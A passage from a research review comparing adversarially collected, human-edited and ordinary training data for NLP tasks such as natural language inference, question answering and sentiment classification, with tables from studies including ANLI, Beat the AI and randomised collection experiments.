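| Sample plus ANLI | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 / 89.6 |
| All SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| Same size, 17% ANLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 / 90.7 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that a model learns more per example from adversarial data than from ordinary data. This is true on ANLI's own development sets, but on SNLI and MultiNLI no score changes by more than half a point. Those results show only that ANLI can replace some ordinary data there without harm.

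The large gains on ANLI have several possible causes. Its training and development examples come from the same sources, mostly long Wikipedia passages, and were written to fool a model. A model trained on ordinary pairs, such as SNLI's, whose premises are single captions, has to handle unfamiliar text as well as difficult hypotheses. The fact-checking dataset FEVER offers a rough test of how much the text matters, because its claims are also about Wikipedia. Adding FEVER to SNLI and MultiNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 1 test set from 47.6% to 54.0%, and adding the 17,000 round 1 training examples raised it to 68.7%. Familiarity with the source therefore seems to explain some of the gain but not most of it.

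Training on one round of examples improves a model's accuracy on the next round only slightly. BERT is the better model for checking this because annotators were not trying to fool it in rounds 2 and 3. Training on the round 1 examples raised its accuracy on round 2 from 28.9% to 32.6%, although both rounds use Wikipedia passages chosen in the same way. Adding the round 2 examples raised it to 45.2%. Round 3 followed the same pattern, with BERT scoring 33.4% after training on the first two rounds and 46.1% after training on the third as well.

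Nie and colleagues also compared training on equal numbers of confirmed model errors and unverified examples. The confirmed errors were much more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on unverified examples did no better than chance. The development sets contain only confirmed errors, which favors training on them. Still, the confirmed errors may account for much of the value of ANLI's training set, even though most of its examples are unverified.

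### Stress tests with and without ANLI

The stress tests of Naik and colleagues come from outside ANLI. Nie and colleagues write that ANLI seems particularly useful for the tests on antonyms, numbers, negation and word overlap. Their RoBERTa model does better than the 2018 systems on all four, but RoBERTa is a much stronger model than those systems, so isolating the effect of ANLI requires comparing RoBERTa trained with and without it. The table gives this comparison for the matched version of each test and for the "Hard" part of SNLI, which contains the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

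| Test | 2018 system | RoBERTa without ANLI | RoBERTa with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 28.8 | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 14.4 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Negation | 48.8 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 50.0 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Length | 58.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Spelling | 58.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| SNLI, Hard part | 72.7 | 84.5 | 84.7 |

Training on ANLI raised the numerical score by 18.5 points and the antonym score by about 4, but made almost no difference to the negation or word overlap scores. It also made almost no difference on the Hard part of SNLI, where a model that relied less on cues in the hypothesis should have improved.

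The numerical gain fits ANLI's content, because its writers used numbers much more often than SNLI's did and the model was therefore trained on far more dates and quantities. Non-adversarial hypotheses about numbers might have had the same effect. The model trained with ANLI also had 163,000 more training examples, which favours ANLI in the comparison.

### Three models in the loop

Reading comprehension offers a better-controlled comparison. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts et al., 2020) started from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. A worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and then a model trained on SQuAD answered the same question. If the two answers overlapped enough, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Unlike in ANLI, only questions that the model answered incorrectly went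 into the data.

The researchers repeated this with three models in turn: BiDAF (an older network without BERT's large-scale pretraining), BERT, and RoBERTa. Each round produced 10,000 training questions and 1,000 each for validation and testing. As a control, the researchers drew 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so that the source texts and the number of examples were the same.

The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on each set. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 as the best score. DROP is another reading comprehension dataset, and NaturalQuestions consists of questions collected without a model in the loop.

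| Trained on | SQuAD | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa | DROP | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

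Training on any of the three adversarial sets improved RoBERTa's answers to adversarial questions. Training on questions that BiDAF, a much weaker model, had answered wrongly raised RoBERTa's score on the questions written against RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on RoBERTa's own set did. Data collected with an outdated model can therefore still help train a newer one.

The gains on DROP are large, but DROP is not a fully independent test because its questions were also written against BiDAF. NaturalQuestions is the only test here that is both new to the models and not adversarially written. Training on the BiDAF questions raised RoBERTa's score on it by 4.1 points and BERT's by 1.6. Repeated runs of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD varied by about 3 points, so the safest conclusion is that the BiDAF questions were as good as ordinary ones.

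Training on questions written against stronger models helped less on ordinary data. RoBERTa's SQuAD score fell from 80.0 to 75.1 to 72.1 as the model in the loop improved, and its NaturalQuestions score also fell. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions moved further from ordinary ones, or that models learn poorly from data designed to defeat them. Flawed or overly hard questions may also contribute. Three other people tried to answer each validation and test question, and at least one succeeded on 88% of those written against BiDAF but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers removed the questions that all three people failed to answer, but they did not check the training questions individually, so perhaps a sixth of the training questions written against RoBERTa are also flawed or too hard for people.

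The results also depend on the model being trained. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, BiDAF could not learn from adversarial questions. When it trained on the questions it had failed instead of on SQuAD, its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9, and its score on its own adversarial test set did not improve.

Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Its score on the questions written against it rose from 5.9 to 26.7, though it had trained on no adversarial examples. When a test set is built from one model's errors, that model's low score is therefore partly due to chance, and improvement should be measured from the score of a model retrained on the original data. Some of BERT's rise from zero on ANLI's round 1 may also be due to chance.

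Training on SQuAD and the adversarial data together removed the loss on ordinary questions. With all of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD. Adding any one of the adversarial sets raised this to between 86.5 and 86.7, and adding all three raised it to 86.9. With all three, the score on the questions that beat RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 52.7.

The comparison with SQuAD does not control for who wrote the questions or how much they cost. Different workers wrote SQuAD's questions. Bartolo and colleagues admitted only people who passed a training task that the researchers checked by hand, and they discarded all the work of anyone whose success rate fell below 80%, so better writers could explain part of the benefit. The 36,000 questions cost about $27,000, or 75 cents each including screening and checks, and the researchers compared equal numbers of questions rather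 than equal spending.

### Ambiguous examples

Accuracy also doesn't always reflect changes in a model's confidence. In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) trained RoBERTa models on SNLI and MultiNLI, on ANLI alone, and on all three. They tested the models on about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI examples, each labeled by 100 people. If 60 people choose neutral and 40 choose entailment, a model that gives neutral a probability of 99% predicts the most popular label, but its confidence doesn't reflect their disagreement.

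They measured this with perplexity, which is 1 when all the probability is on one label and 3 when the three labels are equally likely. In the example, the annotators' perplexity is almost 2 and the model's is about 1.1. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the three training sets. But the model trained on ANLI alone had very low perplexity on many more examples, and its perplexity rose less as people disagreed more. When it was more than 80% confident about an SNLI example, its confidence was also a worse guide to whether it was right. This last effect was borderline on MultiNLI.

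Li and Michael suspect that filtering for agreement caused the problem, since ANLI's rules exclude confirmed errors on which the verifiers can't agree. That can explain only a little, because nobody verified most of the training examples. They also suggest that writers may have looked for clear-cut mistakes, or that the model was less familiar with SNLI and MultiNLI. The experiment did not correct for ANLI being much smaller than those two corpora together. The practical result is still reassuring, because the model trained on all three datasets did not show the problem, and most projects mix ANLI with ordinary data.

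### Edited film reviews

The strongest results for edited data come from the film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, on 1,707 original reviews. It correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the edited ones. Training on the originals and their edited copies together raised these scores to 81.7% (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0%. Training on twice as many originals, with no edited copies, gave 80.4% and 59.6%, so the extra examples alone don't explain the improvement.

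BERT had less room to improve because it already scored 82.2% on edited reviews when trained on 1,707 original reviews. Training it on the combined data instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its score on edited reviews from 86.1% to 95.1% and lowered its score on original reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%.

The same pool of people edited the training and test reviews, and their edits contain their own cues. A Bi-LSTM trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on other edited reviews and 62.5% on originals. Reviews from other sources are therefore a better test. The table shows percentage accuracy on Amazon product reviews, Twitter messages and Yelp reviews, first for models trained on the combined data and then for those trained on 3,400 original film reviews. ELMo is a pretrained model that preceded BERT.

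| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

The edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which can raise the score of a model that favours the more common label. In their later paper on why edits work, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the test sets and tried four models again. The edits helped in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. Some gains changed considerably, shrinking from 15.7 points to 4.3 for Naive Bayes on Amazon and growing from 3.6 to 10.2 for BERT on Twitter. Human edits also gave better results than texts rewritten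 by four automatic style-transfer systems.

Another experiment supports the idea that the words editors left alone contain weak cues. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original reviews and trained models on the remaining text, which should fit either a positive or a negative review. Simple models still classified 58% to 60% of complete reviews correctly, while BERT scored 49%, no better than guessing.

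These comparisons treat an original review and an edited one as equal, but the researchers had to pay for every edit, while another 17,000 labelled reviews already existed. When trained on 19,000 original reviews, BERT scored 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on edited ones. Adding the edits to the training data raised only the score on edited reviews, to 93.9%. The out-of-domain comparison used 3,400 reviews, so it doesn't show whether edits are worth buying for someone who already has a large collection.

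### Edited sentence pairs

In NLI, training on the edits improved accuracy on edited test pairs but not on others. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT trained on 8,330 original and edited pairs with BERT trained on 8,330 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edits raised accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with edited premises, where a model that ignores the premise must fail, and from 66.1% to 69.6% on pairs with edited hypotheses. On ordinary SNLI pairs, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs gave 54.3% on edited premises and 74.3% on edited hypotheses, so a large amount of ordinary data could replace the hypothesis edits but not the premise edits.

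Huang and colleagues then tested the data outside SNLI. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,330 original and edited pairs, on five different samples of 8,330 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,666 seed examples alone. They trained on each set 20 times with varying settings and compared the median scores on MultiNLI's 20,000 validation pairs. The combined original and edited pairs did no better than the same number of ordinary pairs, though both did better than the seeds alone.

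Results were similar on most of their challenge sets, including one that tests vocabulary, sentence structure, logic and general knowledge. The main exception was the negation stress test, where the edits made the model worse. They conclude that if editing a pair takes as long as writing one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

MultiNLI may be too similar to SNLI to show a benefit from training on the edits. Its writers followed much the same instructions as SNLI's, so shortcuts learned from SNLI still often give the right answer there, and a model that stops using them loses some accuracy. Film reviews and restaurant reviews have less in common than SNLI and MultiNLI do, so cues such as a film's genre are less reliable. This explanation is incomplete, because the edits also failed to help on the negation test, where the shortcut gives wrong answers.

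### What an edited question costs

*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) includes the price of an edit in its experiment. Workers reversed the answer to a yes-or-no question from BoolQ by adding or removing at most four words. They saw how RoBERTa responded to their edits and kept editing until it had little confidence in the correct answer, so the method combines minimal edits with a model in the loop. After other workers had checked the answers, the dataset had 17,323 questions in about 4,000 groups, each built from one seed question.

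Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one r units. A group of one seed and three edits then costs:

cost of a group = 1 + 3r

With a budget of 1,500 units, ordinary collection yields 1,500 questions. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a group of one new question and three edits costs 2 units, so the same budget pays for 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. If an edit costs as much as a new question, the budget pays for 375 groups, or 1,500 questions, which cover fewer subjects than the 1,500 from ordinary collection.

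Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on datasets of each kind. They tested it on BoolQ's own test set, 339 BoolQ questions edited by experts, and 260 yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset. When an edited question cost as much as a new one, edited and ordinary data gave about the same results on the expert edits and MultiRC. Edited data gave better results once an edit cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question. The paper's summary reports gains at that price of 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC, but the caption of the results plot gives 3% to 5%. When an edit cost a third as much as a new question, the gains were about 10% and 5%.

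On MultiRC, 5% amounts to 13 questions, so the exact figures mean little. The price is also partly a guess, because Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question but assumed that a new one would cost 60 cents. Huang and colleagues, like Joshi and He, cite later work led by Samuel Bowman on collecting NLI data, in which editing an example took about as much effort as writing a new one. If edits cost as much as new questions, Khashabi and colleagues' results show no clear advantage for editing.

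They also compared full training sets of nearly equal size, about 9,700 questions from the edited dataset and 9,400 from BoolQ. Training on the edited dataset gave a higher score than training on BoolQ on MultiRC (76.5% against 70.3%), but lower scores on the expert edits (69.3% against 71.1%) and on BoolQ itself (78.6% against 86.1%). Training on both sets, roughly twice as much data, gave the best scores on MultiRC (78.8%) and the expert edits (76.4%), and scored less than a point lower on BoolQ than training on BoolQ alone. As with SQuAD, the counterexamples worked best when combined with ordinary data.

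### Kinds of edit

Joshi and He offer an explanation for these mixed results. Their linear model predicts that a learner will neglect any meaningful feature that editors leave alone. To test this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits into six kinds using automatic rules:

- negation: a negating word appears or disappears
- quantifier: a number or quantity changes
- word: a few words give way to others of the same grammatical type
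- insertion: words are only added
- deletion: words are only removed
- phrase: a short phrase gives way to another, and the rest of the sentence keeps its structure

They trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of one kind, then tested it on edits of every kind. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
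|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word edits or insertions raised scores on the same kind of edit by more than 4 points, but usually lowered them on other kinds. A model trained on insertions scored 14 points below the baseline on negation, even though the baseline was trained without any edited pairs. Training on phrase edits carried over better to other kinds, probably because the category is broad enough to include changes much like those in the other groups. The spread between runs was wide for some averages, up to about 5 points, but only 4 of the 15 scores on kinds of edit absent from training were above the baseline.

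The BoolQ results support the theory less well. Joshi and He kept most of the original training questions and replaced 683 with edits of one kind. Models again did best on the kind of edit they had trained on, but they also beat the baseline in 10 of 12 tests on other kinds. Models trained on negation edits did slightly worse than the baseline on word and phrase edits. Narrow edits seem to do less damage when they make up only a small part of the training data.

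Training on more kinds of edits also improved accuracy on new data. Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples while adding one kind of edit at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with each addition, and with all the kinds included it was higher than after training on unedited pairs.

With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, edited data gave better results on MultiNLI than the same number of ordinary pairs, but with more examples, ordinary pairs did better. Each new ordinary pair can bring a new situation and a new reason for its label, whereas more edits mostly repeat kinds of change already in the data. Huang and colleagues used more than 8,000 pairs, which helps explain why they found no benefit.

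Joshi and He found that training on more BoolQ edits lowered F1 on MultiRC, whereas Khashabi and colleagues found a 6-point gain in accuracy on much the same questions. Joshi and He used F1 because the test set has unequal numbers of yes and no answers, but it's not clear whether the difference in metric explains the disagreement.

The effect of the edited data also depended on pretraining. When Joshi and He trained BERT on the edited SNLI data, it scored 60.2% on MultiNLI, against 59.7% with ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. A better-pretrained model may already have learned most of what the edits could teach it, and so gain more from the variety in ordinary pairs.

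These problems may not have appeared with film reviews because reviews are longer. An editor can often reverse the label of an NLI pair by changing one word, but usually has to change several judgements to reverse the label of a review. A single edited review therefore covers more of the reasons for its label. Joshi and He did not test reviews, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### A later retest

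Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, trained newer models on both datasets from Kaushik and colleagues and compared them with models trained on equal amounts of original data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the original data and then for the edited data. The sentiment column averages accuracy across four outside sources: Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and a second collection of film reviews. Sentence-BERT is a relative of BERT designed for comparing sentences.

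| Model | Sentiment, average | MultiNLI, matched | Negation stress test | Word-overlap stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.4 → 86.3 | 57.4 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 35.4 | 50.8 → 54.7 |
| RoBERTa | 87.1 → 87.7 | 70.4 → 70.4 | 52.5 → 45.8 | 61.8 → 64.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | 84.1 → 85.1 | 53.9 → 55.9 | 45.2 → 35.1 | 48.3 → 54.9 |

The edits still improved sentiment results, but only by about one point, much less than in the original experiments. On Yelp, they lowered accuracy for all three models by 1 to 2 points, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had found clear gains. The NLI results agree with the earlier ones. The edits gave little or no benefit on MultiNLI, least of all for RoBERTa, and markedly lowered scores on negation. The gains on word overlap are surprising because Joshi and He had found that the edits strengthened that cue in the data. These gains are uncertain, however, because scores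 on this test varied by up to 7 points between runs.

Qiu and colleagues think the problem is partly how models are trained on edits. Standard training rewards a model only for choosing the right label, and the quickest way to tell an original from its edited copy is to look at the changed words. They placed each original in the same training batch as its copies and added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. Each example's representation must also differ from those of many unrelated examples, which encourages the model to use the rest of the text.

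With this method, RoBERTa's average over MultiNLI and three stress tests rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, above the 64.7% it reached with ordinary data and standard training. BERT's rose from 52.7% to 55.6%. The contrastive loss may account for much of RoBERTa's gain, since RoBERTa reached 65.9% with a similar loss and machine-paraphrased copies of ordinary pairs, without any edits that change the label. BERT reached only 52.4% that way, so the human edits seem to have contributed more to its gain.

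## Experiments that vary only how the data are collected

Comparisons between existing datasets can't separate the effect of the collection method from the effects of other differences, such as the choice of writers. To isolate that effect, researchers have to collect both kinds of data at the same time, on the same texts, and randomly assign workers to write one kind or the other.

Each group of writers in such an experiment is called an arm. Random assignment matters because people who choose to play against a model may be more inventive or more patient than people who choose a plain writing task. With a few hundred writers, random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly across the arms, so researchers don't have to measure them. But writers in an adversarial arm usually have a different goal, see the model's answers and can earn a bonus, so the experiment measures the combined effect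 of all three.

### A randomised study of question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 people write questions about Wikipedia passages and mark the words that answered them. They randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of an article, and wrote five questions per passage.

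Every writer earned 75 cents per passage. Writers in the adversarial arms got another 15 cents for each question the model answered wrongly, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

Most of those questions never entered the comparison. For BERT, the researchers kept only the passages on which at least one question had fooled it, and counted how many of the five had done so. If three had, the passage contributed three questions to each of three training sets:

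- the three questions that fooled BERT
- three of the five questions from the BERT arm, drawn at random whether or not they fooled it
- three of the five questions from the ordinary arm, also drawn at random

Each set has 11,330 training questions, and all the sets have the same number of questions about any given passage, so neither topic nor size can explain a difference between them. The researchers built three more sets of about 14,600 questions in the same way for ELECTRA.

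They trained three models on each set and tested them on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 outside datasets from the 2019 MRQA competition. The table shows averages of their published exact-match scores for the BERT sets. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the correct one.

| Model trained | Test data | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the BERT arm | Ordinary questions |
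|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | 12 outside datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | 12 outside datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other people's adversarial questions, most clearly for RoBERTa. On the outside datasets, all three models had their best average scores after training on ordinary questions. For BERT, this advantage was statistically significant on 9 of the 12 datasets. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

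Some of BERT's drop in score may come from unstable training. Across ten training runs on the questions written to fool a model, its scores on the outside datasets had standard deviations of up to 8 points, compared with mostly around 1 point for runs on ordinary questions. RoBERTa trained more steadily, and its scores dropped less.

DROP was the main exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on it after training on ordinary questions, 34.1% after the fooling questions and 38.1% after the random adversarial ones. ELECTRA showed a smaller gain and BERT none. DROP's questions require arithmetic and counting, and its builders collected them with a model in the loop, so it resembles the adversarial data in both respects. Without DROP, RoBERTa's advantage from training on ordinary questions over random adversarial ones grows from 1.3 points to 2.6.

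Mixing the new questions with older data did not reverse the order. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets after training on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7% and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooling questions lowered it to 42.2%. (For ELECTRA, most of the published scores with the fooling questions added are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.) In *Beat the AI*, adding adversarial questions to all of SQuAD did not reduce performance on SQuAD itself, but the older data there outnumbered each adversarial set by almost nine to one, compared with two to one here.

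### Why the questions that fooled the model helped least

The random adversarial questions came from the same writers as the fooling ones and covered the same passages, yet they were better training data on nearly every test. The two sets also overlap heavily. The fooling questions average 3.3 per passage, so about two thirds of the questions in a random draw must have fooled BERT too. Replacing about a third of the fooling questions with ones that BERT had answered correctly raised BERT's outside average by almost 7 points and RoBERTa's by more than 4.

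Flawed questions are one likely reason. When a writer marks the wrong answer as correct, the model will almost always be scored as wrong, so keeping only the questions that fool the model raises the share of flawed ones. If 10% of all the questions about these passages are flawed, every flawed question fools the model, and two thirds of all questions fool it, then 15% of the questions that fool it are flawed. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and threw out a writer's work if at least a fifth of the checked examples failed the check. Writers also earned their bonus whenever the model was scored as wrong, with no check on the individual question.

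Selection also changes the kinds of questions in the data. The table shows the first word of the 1,130 development questions in each of the three BERT sets.

| First word | Fooled BERT | Random from the BERT arm | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, and the writers noticed and asked fewer "who" and "when" questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT removed many of the rest. The fooling set therefore has a third as many "when" questions as the ordinary data. This puts a model trained on it at a disadvantage on tests such as TriviaQA, where such questions are common. BERT scored 28.6% on TriviaQA after training on the ordinary data and 16.1% after training on the fooling set.

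Numerical questions, by contrast, became more common. In samples of 100, 7 of the ordinary questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 11 of the fooling ones and 18 of the random adversarial ones. This is consistent with the gains on DROP. In the ELECTRA samples, the count stayed between 8 and 10 in every set, so the increase depended on which model the writers faced.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. But trying did not make the questions much harder. Before any retraining, BERT answered 32.5% of the ordinary test questions exactly and 29.6% of the random adversarial ones. Both figures are far below its 73% on familiar questions, so most of the difficulty came from the passages or from how crowdworkers write, rather than from the attempt to fool BERT.

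### A second randomised comparison, with the opposite result

Later in 2021, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues ran another randomised experiment on question answering, reported in *Models in the Loop*, which shares some authors with *Beat the AI*. They collected 2,000 training questions in each of 20 arms. Most arms tested a writing assistant, a program that suggests questions that the worker can accept, change or ignore. Two arms had no assistant and compared ordinary with adversarial writing directly. The table gives the results for these two arms, with F1 scores for an ELECTRA model trained on each set.

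| | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per question | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Questions that fooled the model in the loop | 0.63% | 1.86% |
| F1 on SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| F1 on questions that beat BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| F1 on questions that beat BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| F1 on questions that beat RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| F1 on the MRQA datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

On MRQA, the collection where adversarial data had done worse in the earlier study, adversarial data now led by 6.8 points. This gap is unlikely to be luck, because the other 18 arms show the same pattern, but a single pair of small datasets could differ this much by chance. The 16 adversarial arms, with or without an assistant, scored between 54.5 and 58.8, and the four ordinary arms scored between 52.0 and 54.3, so the worst adversarial arm did slightly better than the best ordinary one.

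The gain cannot come mainly from exposing the model's errors, because fewer than 40 of the 2,000 adversarial questions fooled it. Some assistants raised the share of questions that fooled the model to more than 9%, but models trained on those questions scored only about 55 on MRQA, below the 58.8 of the arm without an assistant. Trying to fool the model clearly helped here, and these results support the idea that trying matters more than succeeding.

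Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **Checking.** Bartolo and colleagues had three people check every question and paid the bonus only if the question was valid. A careless question earned nothing extra.
- **Selection.** They kept the valid questions whether or not these had fooled the model. The closest equivalent in the earlier study is the random adversarial set, which trailed ordinary data by only 1 to 3 points.
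- **The model in the loop.** Their ELECTRA had already trained on SQuAD, on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on machine-made adversarial questions. A weak model can reward a single cheap trick many times over. A strong one gives writers little to repeat, so their questions may stay more varied.
- **Size.** Their training sets had 2,000 questions instead of 11,330. They note that the advantage of adversarial data tends to be larger when there is little data.

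Checking and selection are probably the most important of these differences. They would also explain why the data in *Beat the AI* became less useful for ordinary tests as the model in the loop got stronger. Neither randomised study varied the checking alone, so its effect can only be inferred by comparing the two studies.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

In both question-answering studies, the model stayed fixed while people wrote examples. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* examined what happens when researchers retrain the model repeatedly. Its authors suspected that the first randomised study had found no general benefit because it stopped after one round, whereas ANLI had run for three.

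Twenty rounds on thousands of texts would have cost too much, so the study used a smaller task. Each hypothesis was about one of ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as the physics of sound, yellow fever and the childhood of Michael Faraday. The task had only two labels, entailed and not entailed. One arm used no model, another used a static model, and the third used a dynamic model. The arms ran in parallel at the same times of day, and no worker could join more than one.

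Workers wrote 550 hypotheses a round in each arm, or 11,000 per arm. Other workers checked them all, and between 6,900 and 7,700 per arm passed. As in the second question-answering study, valid hypotheses stayed in the data even if the model had labelled them correctly.

For the main test, the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same paragraphs without a model in the loop. They removed 21 because too many people had labelled them differently. Individual crowdworkers agreed with the remaining labels 93.2% of the time.

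Models trained on ordinary data were the most accurate for the first four rounds. Their accuracy then levelled off, while that of models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa trained on the dynamic arm's data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than RoBERTa trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The static arm's data produced significantly higher accuracy than ordinary data, but significantly lower accuracy than the dynamic arm's. Collecting data against a fixed model therefore helped, and retraining that model helped further.

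An adversarial hypothesis cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check, so a fair comparison is between 20 ordinary rounds and about ten adversarial ones. The researchers argue that adversarial data is still better value, because further ordinary hypotheses added little once accuracy had levelled off.

The hypotheses also differed. One from the last round of the ordinary arm gives the name of Faraday's mother. One from the dynamic arm reads "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", and checking it requires counting relatives across the paragraph. The table compares equal numbers of hypotheses from each arm, except for the share labelled "not entailed", which is calculated from the full datasets.

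| Measure | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share labelled "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
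| Entailed share where over 90% of words overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The dynamic arm's hypotheses were more varied, though part of the larger vocabulary reflects longer sentences. Part of the fall in hypothesis-only accuracy also reflects a lower baseline. Always answering "not entailed" would score 58.5% in the ordinary arm and 54.6% in the dynamic arm, and the classifier beat those scores by about 17 and 15 points. With only ten paragraphs, the classifier could also learn facts about Faraday from other hypotheses, not only how people phrase false statements.

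The drop in the overlap cue is more convincing. In the ordinary arm, 54.2% of hypotheses made almost entirely of the paragraph's words were entailed, compared with 41.5% of all hypotheses. In the dynamic arm the two figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so overlap barely predicted the label.

The researchers also trained ALBERT, to check whether the data helped only RoBERTa, the model that the writers had attacked. ALBERT scored 69.1% on the expert test before seeing any of the new data, 83.1% after training on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the static arm's data and 85.8% with the dynamic arm's. The three arms ranked in the same order as they had for RoBERTa, but the gap between the dynamic and ordinary arms was 2.7 points, about half of RoBERTa's, so some of the benefit seems to have been specific to RoBERTa.

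All these gains were on new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. On HANS and the mismatched half of MultiNLI, the models from all three arms scored about the same as each other and as RoBERTa before it had trained on any of the new data. MultiNLI is a weak test because the starting model had already trained on its 393,000 examples, and a few thousand more could hardly change much. HANS is more informative. The dynamic arm had nearly removed the overlap cue from its own data, but this did not make the model better at handling overlap in other sentences. A few thousand hypotheses were perhaps too few to undo what the model had learned from a much larger dataset.

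### Linguists instead of a model

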